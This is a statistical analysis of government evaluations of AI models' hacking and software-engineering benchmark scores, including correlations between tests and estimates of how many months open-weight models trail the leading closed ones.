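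The closest software equivalent of a cyber range would be one large project that a model attempts ten times, with a score for each completed stage and for the finished program. Such a test could show whether models that suddenly become able to complete a long attack also suddenly become able to complete a long programming project. In its May 2026 post on cyber progress, UK AISI relied on METR's time horizons for software and cited no long software test of its own, though it said it would continue to evaluate both skills.

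## CAISI's scores for the same models in both domains

CAISI's tables of named models can show whether the models that program best also hack best. In the first half of 2026, hacking scores correlated almost perfectly with scores on PortBench, where a model rewrites a tool in another programming language. The correlation was much weaker with scores on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes reported bugs.

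### Seven models in 2025

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, that November. For the second evaluation, CAISI (2025) put all four models in one table with three American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The comparison used two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, and one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Cybench is the set of competition challenges that the US institute had already used in 2024. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit publicly known vulnerabilities in web applications.

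| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |

For some of these models, the software score was a poor guide to hacking ability. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, but gpt-oss did better on both hacking tests. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were within four points of each other in software and about one point apart on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 led by almost 27 points on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 14 points on CVE-Bench, but tied with it on Cybench and was barely ahead in software.

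A correlation coefficient summarises how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is a model's cyber score, y is its software score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, the coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation is 1 if every extra point in software goes with a fixed number of extra points in cyber, and near 0 if there is no such pattern. CAISI doesn't publish correlations between its benchmarks, so the ones below are new calculations from its scores.

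Across the seven models, SWE-bench Verified has a correlation of 0.88 with CVE-Bench and 0.74 with Cybench. The two hacking tests have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. CVE-Bench therefore correlates slightly more strongly with a programming test than with the other hacking test, which makes it hard to treat the hacking results as a single "cyber score" to compare with software engineering.

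Much of the lower figure is due to DeepSeek R1, the oldest of the seven models, which came last on all three tests. Without it, the correlation between Cybench and SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.74 to 0.45, while the one for CVE-Bench hardly changes, at 0.85. A model that is far behind on every test raises the correlation between them, even if the other models' scores are barely related.

### Was the American lead largest in these two domains?

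In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind American ones in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model. That would be one similarity between the two domains. The table compares DeepSeek V3.1 with the best American model on each of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's later table. The last column divides the American model's odds of success by DeepSeek's.

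| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Lead in points | Extra tasks solved | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5% | 40.0% | 33.5 | 84% | 4.2 |
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7% | 36.7% | 30.0 | 82% | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 66.7% | 54.8% | 11.9 | 22% | 1.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9% | 77.6% | 14.3 | 18% | 3.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8% | 86.2% | 5.6 | 6% | 1.8 |
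| GPQA | Science | 86.9% | 79.3% | 7.6 | 10% | 1.7 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge | 87.7% | 82.2% | 5.5 | 7% | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2% | 89.0% | 1.2 | 1% | 1.1 |

NIST's finding holds for cyber on all three measures. For software, it holds only if "20% more tasks" means 20% more than the number DeepSeek solved. In percentage points, the software lead was smaller than the lead on one of the mathematics tests. In odds, it was about the same as the lead in science and half the lead on OTIS-AIME. The DeepSeek evaluation also included a second software benchmark, Breakpoint, which may have shown a wider gap.

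So American models were much further ahead in hacking than in fixing bugs. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowed the gap on CVE-Bench, where the best American model had twice its odds of success, but the odds ratio on Cybench stayed at 4.2. In software the ratio was 1.6. Judging the Chinese models by SWE-bench Verified alone would have understated how far they trailed in hacking.

### Combining the tables of May and July 2026

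By 2026, CAISI had changed most of its cyber and software engineering tests. For cyber, it now uses CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, and lists Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks. For software engineering, it kept SWE-bench Verified and added PortBench. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.7% in the 2025 table to 89.6% in July 2026, a 4.3-fold increase in the odds of success. An equivalent increase can't be calculated for cyber because no cyber test appears in both years' tables, so the two domains have to be compared across models rather than over time.

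CAISI published scores for four models in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and for five in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear in both, with the same scores apart from rounding, so the two tables cover seven models in total.

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | PortBench (software) | SWE-bench Verified (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
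| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 80.1% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 60% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 43.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 41% | 73% |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 cyber challenges and estimated its results on the rest with a statistical model of how hard each challenge is. The July scores have standard errors of about 3 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 2.5 to 5.4 on PortBench and 1.4 to 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

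| Pair of tests | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench | 0.97 | 0.79 to above 0.99 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 0 to 0.96 |
| PortBench and SWE-bench Verified | 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.97 |

The hacking test agrees better with PortBench than PortBench does with the other software test.

The intervals are wide because there are only seven models. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 0.5 for seven. Converted back to correlations, the interval for r = 0.75 runs from about 0 to 0.96. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the method assumes the models are independent. Three of the seven come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and models from one company tend to share training methods.

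Random error in the scores can't explain why SWE-bench Verified correlates less closely than PortBench with CTF-Archive-Diamond. Error weakens any correlation, and CAISI's standard errors imply that it accounts for about 3% of the variance between models on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 6% on PortBench and 9% on SWE-bench Verified. Even if cyber and software ability were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be about √(0.97 × 0.94) ≈ 0.95 with PortBench and √(0.97 × 0.91) ≈ 0.94 with SWE-bench Verified. The actual correlation is about that high for PortBench but well below that for SWE-bench Verified.

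PortBench and SWE-bench Verified each put 18 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models in the same order as the hacking test. One of the other three pairs is the tie between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. The two software tests' correlations with the hacking test differ more than their rankings do because one test matches the size of the gaps between models better than the other, and most of that difference comes from one model.

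### GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.8

GPT-5.5 scored 22 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the hacking challenges and 17 points higher on PortBench, but 6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. All three gaps are larger than chance would normally produce. The smallest, on SWE-bench Verified, is 2.6 times its standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur about 1% of the time if the models were equally good. Someone who had seen only the PortBench scores would have correctly picked GPT-5.5 as the more dangerous hacker and had a fair idea of its lead, but the SWE-bench Verified scores alone would have led them to pick Opus 4.8.

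The next table shows the cyber scores predicted from each software test, using the straight line that best fits the seven models.

| Model | Actual cyber score | Predicted from PortBench | Predicted from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 33% | 40% |
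| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 33% | 36% |

Predictions based on SWE-bench Verified are within one point for three models and within five for two more, but they are off by about 21 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Opus 4.8. The largest error in predictions based on PortBench is 6 points, for GLM-5.2.

These lines were fitted to the same models they predict. A fairer test is to fit them to the other six models and then forecast GPT-5.5. The PortBench line predicts 63%, 8 points too low, and the SWE-bench Verified line predicts 46%, 24 points too low. Leaving GPT-5.5 out also raises the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and the hacking test from 0.75 to 0.93, close to PortBench's 0.97. SWE-bench Verified was therefore a good guide to every model except the one with the highest hacking score, where a warning would have mattered most.

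The scores for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 show the same pattern. Opus 4.8, the newer of these two Anthropic models, scored 8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which raises the odds of success by a factor of 1.8. It scored less than a point higher on PortBench and about two points higher on the hacking challenges, and both differences could be due to chance. Anthropic's changes made the model better at fixing bugs in Python projects but not noticeably better at porting tools or hacking.

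Refusals may explain part of Opus 4.8's low cyber score. For the July tests, CAISI used versions without the outer safeguards that block harmful requests, but any reluctance that developers had trained into the models remained. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 also scored 17 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, where there is nothing to refuse.

### Why PortBench might be the better guide

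PortBench separates the models more than SWE-bench Verified does. Its scores range from 41% to 80%, much like the hacking scores, which range from 32% to 70.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, even GPT-5.4 mini scores 73%, so all the models are within 17 points of each other, and a developer that focuses on bug-fixing can move its model past several rivals.

Developers also have more opportunity to prepare for SWE-bench Verified, because its 489 problems come from 12 public code repositories. CAISI has noted that solutions can leak to models through the repositories' edit histories. PortBench is unpublished, and CAISI calls it uncontaminated.

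The Chinese results fit this explanation. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, it scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, but only 4 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6, but in CAISI's tests it was 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, 16 on PortBench and 14 on the hacking challenges. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

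The American lead in software, which looked modest in 2025, also varies with the test. In July 2026 the best American model beat GLM-5.2 by 38 points on PortBench but by only 14 on SWE-benchVerified. Its lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cyber test, was 31 points. No lead in science or mathematics exceeded 9 points. NIST's claim that the gap was widest in cyber and software is therefore better supported for 2026 than for 2025. The apparent mismatch between the two domains in 2025 may be partly because SWE-bench Verified was the only software test in the table.

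A third possible reason is that porting and hacking both require long stretches of work without help. CAISI's token budget for each of these tasks is twice its budget for a bug fix. A model porting a tool has to work out what a whole program does, including behaviour nobody has described, and reproduce it. This is closer to reverse engineering than fixing a bug is, because a bug fix starts from a written description of the problem. CAISI's scores aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

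PortBench can also be a poor guide to hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were 18 points apart on PortBench, but GLM-5.2 was only 7 points behind on the hacking challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. CAISI judged the two models' cyber capabilities similar.

The contrast between the two software tests makes programming scores less useful as an early warning of hacking ability. Most programming scores for new models come from public benchmarks, which developers run and report themselves. The score that matched hacking ability best comes from a test that only CAISI can run, and CAISI can test hacking directly at the same time.

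### ExploitBench and the choice of hacking test

Four of the seven models also have scores on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the capture-the-flag challenges but by less than 3 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development, and that smaller gap could be chance. Mythos Preview is slightly behind GPT-5.5 on the challenges but leads it by 16 points on ExploitBench and by 9 on SWE-benchVerified. If ExploitBench were the only hacking test, SWE-bench Verified would look like a reasonable guide to which model is strongest.

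Across these four models, ExploitBench scores have a correlation of 0.90 with PortBench, 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.78 with CTF-Archive-Diamond. With so few models, the 95% interval for each correlation runs from below zero to above 0.99, so their order means little. But in the 2025 table, too, one hacking test correlated more closely with a software test than with the other hacking test.

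The content of the tests could plausibly explain this. ExploitBench covers only one very large program, and a model must find its way through that program's code before it can attack it, just as it must before fixing a bug in a big Python project. Capture-the-flag challenges are usually small and cover many subjects, so they reward broad hacking knowledge. Software scores may therefore best predict the kinds of hacking that involve large, real programs, but four models are too few to confirm this.

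### What general ability alone would predict

Scores for two skills that both rise over several years will correlate even if the skills are unrelated. Suppose the scores for two unrelated skills each rise 10 points a year, and each model's two scores independently differ from their trends by about 3 points. For models released evenly over four years, the trend contributes a variance of 40²/12 ≈ 133 and the individual differences contribute 9, so the correlation is 133/(133 + 9) ≈ 0.94. For models released within five months, the trend contributes about 1.4 and the correlation falls to about 0.14.

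The seven models of 2026 all came out between February and June, so they give a stricter test than AISI's charts, which cover about three years. They still differ a great deal in overall strength, since GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best at the time. Comparing only the four strongest, GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, removes much of that spread. Among these four, the correlation between the capture-the-flag challenges and PortBench stays at 0.97, while the correlation with SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.19. Neither number is precise, and the first mainly reflects the fact that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are well ahead of the two Opus models on both tests. Still, SWE-bench scores were almost no help in predicting how these four models did on the capture-the-flag challenges.

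If a single general ability explained every score, a model that did better on one test would do better on all of them, apart from chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 don't fit this pattern on SWE-bench Verified. A single ability would also make hacking scores correlate about as strongly with science scores as with programming scores, and CAISI's tables include the results needed to compare them. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and OpenAI's FrontierScience has olympiad problems in the same subjects.

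| Test | Correlation with CTF-Archive-Diamond, seven models of 2026 |
|---|---|
| PortBench | 0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 |
| FrontierScience | 0.77 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 |

Two science tests with no programming in them correlated with the hacking scores at least as strongly as SWE-bench Verified did. In 2025, Cybench also correlated slightly more strongly with the OTIS-AIME mathematics problems (0.78) than with SWE-bench Verified (0.74). CVE-Bench, however, correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified (0.88) than with OTIS-AIME (0.52), so the kind of hacking it tests seemed to share something with bug-fixing beyond general ability.

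PortBench's link with hacking also appears to go beyond general ability. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree once both have been adjusted for a third. With x for hacking, y for software and z for science, it is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

FrontierScience has a correlation of 0.775 with both the hacking challenges and PortBench. Adjusting for it lowers the correlation between the hacking challenges and PortBench from 0.967 to (0.967 − 0.775²)/(1 − 0.775²) ≈ 0.92. The same adjustment leaves a correlation of only 0.25 between the hacking challenges and SWE-bench Verified. Adjusting for GPQA-Diamond instead leaves 0.93 for PortBench and 0.71 for SWE-bench Verified, so the SWE-bench Verified result depends heavily on which science test is used as a proxy for general ability.

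These adjustments probably remove too little. FrontierScience scores have standard errors of about 3 points, and their standard deviation across models is only 4. A measure this noisy captures only part of a model's general ability, and the rest can be mistaken for a special link between porting and hacking.

PortBench may track hacking well mainly because it is hard, unpublished and far from its ceiling, and so measures general ability better than SWE-bench Verified can. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, give some reason to suspect this. CAISI tested three of the models on a version that is not public. GPT-5.5 got 79%, Opus 4.6 got 63% and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 46%. Their PortBench scores were 78%, 60% and 44%. The puzzles involve neither hacking nor software engineering, yet they separate the three models by nearly the same margins. If PortBench mainly measures general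 ability, a close match with hacking is no evidence that programming and hacking share particular skills. PortBench would remain just as useful for prediction until a developer trained a model specifically for programming or hacking.

### Evaluations since July 2026

CAISI next assessed Kimi K3, in a joint assessment with UK AISI in July that covered only cyber, so it adds no software score. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, and reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5, so the order is the same on both hacking tests. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment, up from 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so the same model's score can differ by 2.6 points between two runs of the same test.

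The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Chinese model produced any complete exploits on ExploitBench, while the leading American models produced them for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and NIST lists an item on it among the publications of CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI. In a report on Chinese AI that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that NIST had identified the newest model from Zhipu, Z.ai's older name, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. According to the committee, an American developer found in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

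If that is right, the hacking ability of Z.ai's models rose sharply within a few months, and PortBench would be a good test of whether their software engineering improved as much. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and Mythos Preview scored 80%. If the new model scored near 80%, the close link between the two domains seen in the spring would hold even for a sudden jump in hacking ability. A score still near 42% would mean that hacking can improve without a similar gain in software engineering when a developer improves hacking in particular.

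## How many months open-weight models trail in cyber and in software

If the House committee's account is right, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. Measuring lags in months makes cyber and software comparable, even when their tests have nothing else in common. CAISI's scores suggest that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed leaders by about five months in cyber and somewhat longer in software. Kimi K3.1 Pro may trail by more in cyber than in software, because its developer deliberately weakened its hacking ability.

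### Counting the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind by the same measure.

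The lag would shrink to about 52 days if it were measured to late October, when Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro through its own service. The date the weights were published matters more for misuse, because only published weights let people remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The lag also keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old.

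Measured lags move in steps because leading closed models come out weeks or months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under Raschka's rule, an open-weight model slightly better than Opus 4.5 counts as level with Opus 4.6, while one slightly worse counts as level with Opus 4.5 and gets a lag about two and a half months longer. The institutes instead pick the closed model with the most similar results, but they choose from the same short list. A small difference in scores can therefore produce a difference of two or three months between a cyber lag and a software lag.

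UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get equally capable open-weight ones. As Raschka points out, companies may have private models that reached the same level earlier, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

### CAISI's capability score

CAISI needs a common scale to match models that did not all take the same tests. It borrows one from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams, with the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

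p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The log-odds of success are therefore θ − δ. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together to find the values that best reproduce the models' results. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so their log-odds differ by exactly the difference in their abilities. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds, which makes one unit of log-odds about 174 points.

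In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of the time one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points, so the ratio could be from about 11 to 18 if the two errors are independent.

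CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI's trend lines also show the leading American models roughly eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones.

A gap in points doesn't convert into a fixed number of months. Opus 4.6 scored 999, so an open-weight model with the same score in April 2026 would have been 261 points behind GPT-5.5 but less than three months behind Opus 4.6.

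### The missing software score

CAISI fits one score to all its benchmarks and another to the cyber benchmarks alone. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give no score for software alone. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber, it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

Those two matches alone don't show that GLM-5.2 was weaker outside cyber. If GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had about the same overall score, GLM-5.2 could match both, and the overall lag would be longer only because GPT-5.2 came out first.

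Individual test results give more direct evidence. GLM-5.2 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 on all of CAISI's current science and mathematics tests, though a special prompt from Z.ai raised its mathematics scores. On the other current tests outside cyber, it scored lower than Opus 4.6 only on PortBench and, by a small margin, on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI's published scores allow a rough estimate of the software lag. In the two and a half months between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the odds of success grew 2.4-fold on PortBench and 2.8-fold on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the capture-the-flag benchmark. Opus 4.6's odds on PortBench were 2.1 times GLM-5.2's. At the same pace, a 2.1-fold gain would have taken ln 2.1 / ln 2.4 × 2.5 ≈ 2.1 months, so the leading models would have been at GLM-5.2's level about two months before Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 came out a little over four months before GLM-5.2, which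 makes the software lag about six and a half months.

| Open-weight model | Opus 4.6's odds relative to the model's, cyber | The same, PortBench | Estimated cyber lag | Estimated software lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 4 months | 4.5 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by about the same number of months in cyber and in software. GLM-5.2 trails by more in software than in cyber, but the difference is smaller than the usual interval between leading closed models.

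The estimates probably understate the lags, because progress in spring 2026 was unusually fast. If the leaders had improved half as fast before February, GLM-5.2's lags would be about five and a half months in cyber and eight and a half in software. A slower earlier pace would also help explain why CAISI estimates DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag at eight months rather than four.

### Short tasks and long attacks

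AISI measures the lag of open-weight models in cyber only, using two kinds of test. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on 70 narrow tasks and on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network.

| Model | Test | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
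| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI's summary puts the lag at four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones implies a longer lag, because the model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading cyber models even when it was new.

The narrow-task results look reliable. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and the matches stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. On one range, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 followed Opus 4.6's progress as far as step 11 and then stalled. The lag is four months if GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 and seven months if it matches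 Opus 4.5.

On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the leaders by two or three months less than CAISI found they do overall. On The Last Ones, a longer task, GLM-5.2 loses that advantage and DeepSeek V4 Pro loses some or all of it. So whether open-weight models seem closer to the leaders in cyber than they do overall depends on how long the hacking task is.

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Faster progress by the leading models could account for the whole drop to four to seven months, even if the gap in ability stayed the same. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking fell from 8 months to 4.7 when it looked only at recent models. If the leaders really sped up that much, the same gap in ability would correspond to a lag of about three and a half to six months instead of six to ten.

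AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ greatly between models. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. If each run had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 70 runs would be about three in four. The lag is therefore shorter for an attacker who has a fixed budget and can tolerate repeated failures.

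### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, those models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, while Kimi K3 scored 32%. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the institutes report that it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten.

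The gap looks smaller in months. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and the early version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22, so Kimi K3's nearest match is Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Mythos Preview, which had already got further than Kimi K3, was a little over three months older, so the lag was probably between three and five months. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, had already scored 40.7% and 57.2%, so the lag was at least about three months.

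A lag of three to five months can mean a large gap in ability because the leading models had advanced so quickly. On ExploitBench, their odds of reaching a marker were nearly seven times Kimi K3's.

The joint test included no software tasks. On the general index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which is close to the lower estimate for cyber. Kimi K3's results don't show a clear difference between the general and cyber lags.

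### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company improved it with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. But Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it.

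AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the older ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June 2026, and neither model completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro was therefore about four months behind the closed frontier when Moonshot launched it in October, and about five months behind when Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while openly available models have become better at hacking.

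K3.1 Pro seems to have trailed by much less in software than in hacking, where it was four or five months behind. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, so K3.1 Pro was almost level with the best closed models. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and Kimi K3 55.95%.

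But the software results come from the developer, and developers' results have been misleading before. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched models about two months old by its developer's figures, but CAISI put it eight months behind. If K3.1 Pro did worse on PortBench by a similar margin, its software lag could easily be as long as its cyber lag. A PortBench score would be the simplest way to find out.

Moonshot's cuts could also affect some hacking tests more than others. On a range, a model has to explore a network, collect passwords and move between machines, and it can do much of this without writing a new exploit. ExploitBench depends almost entirely on exploit writing, the skill Moonshot set out to reduce. K3.1 Pro may therefore trail by more than five months on ExploitBench, even though its lag on the ranges did not change.

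### Why the lags might differ

One possible reason is that developers train for the benchmarks they advertise. That could explain why GLM-5.2 did relatively well on SWE-bench Verified. It would not explain why GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.6 in hacking than on PortBench, since Z.ai published no cyber results for it. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, so solutions may have leaked into the training data, but AISI's separate set of narrow tasks showed the same four-month lag.

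The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's cyber results are weak because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see plenty of programming but few exploits, and would learn to program better than to hack.

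The evidence for this is thin. The accusation concerns Moonshot, and GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag in cyber than on PortBench. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 was also weak in mathematics, and treats both weaknesses as possible signs of distillation. Filters against hacking can't explain a weakness in mathematics. A longer cyber lag for K3.1 Pro has a simpler explanation, since Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability.

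Difficulty with long tasks explains more of the results. The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on short technical tasks, attacks with many stages, and open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real systems. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on the short tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to complete one of the multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often finished the early stages but never a whole attack. In the open-ended searches, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success. Irregular concludes that open-weight models are limited less by gaps in basic hacking knowledge than by being too unreliable to keep a long operation going.

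This fits AISI's finding that both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail by more on The Last Ones than on narrow tasks. It also fits GLM-5.2's software results, since fixing one bug is usually a shorter job than rewriting a whole tool. If task length is the main cause, a fair comparison of cyber and software lags needs tasks of similar length. Comparing AISI's narrow tasks with PortBench would make open-weight models look relatively good at hacking, and comparing The Last Ones with SWE-bench Verified would make them look relatively good at programming.

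AISI is more cautious than Irregular, because a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of its plan. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits on ExploitBench, which suggests that limited skill also plays a part, since occasional lapses over a long run would normally leave at least a few successes.

### Objections to CAISI's method

The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro is mainly about which tests to use. CAISI's set includes unpublished tests that DeepSeek can't check. CAISI chose the set in advance, so it didn't pick tests after seeing the results, but a set chosen in advance can still favour some models.

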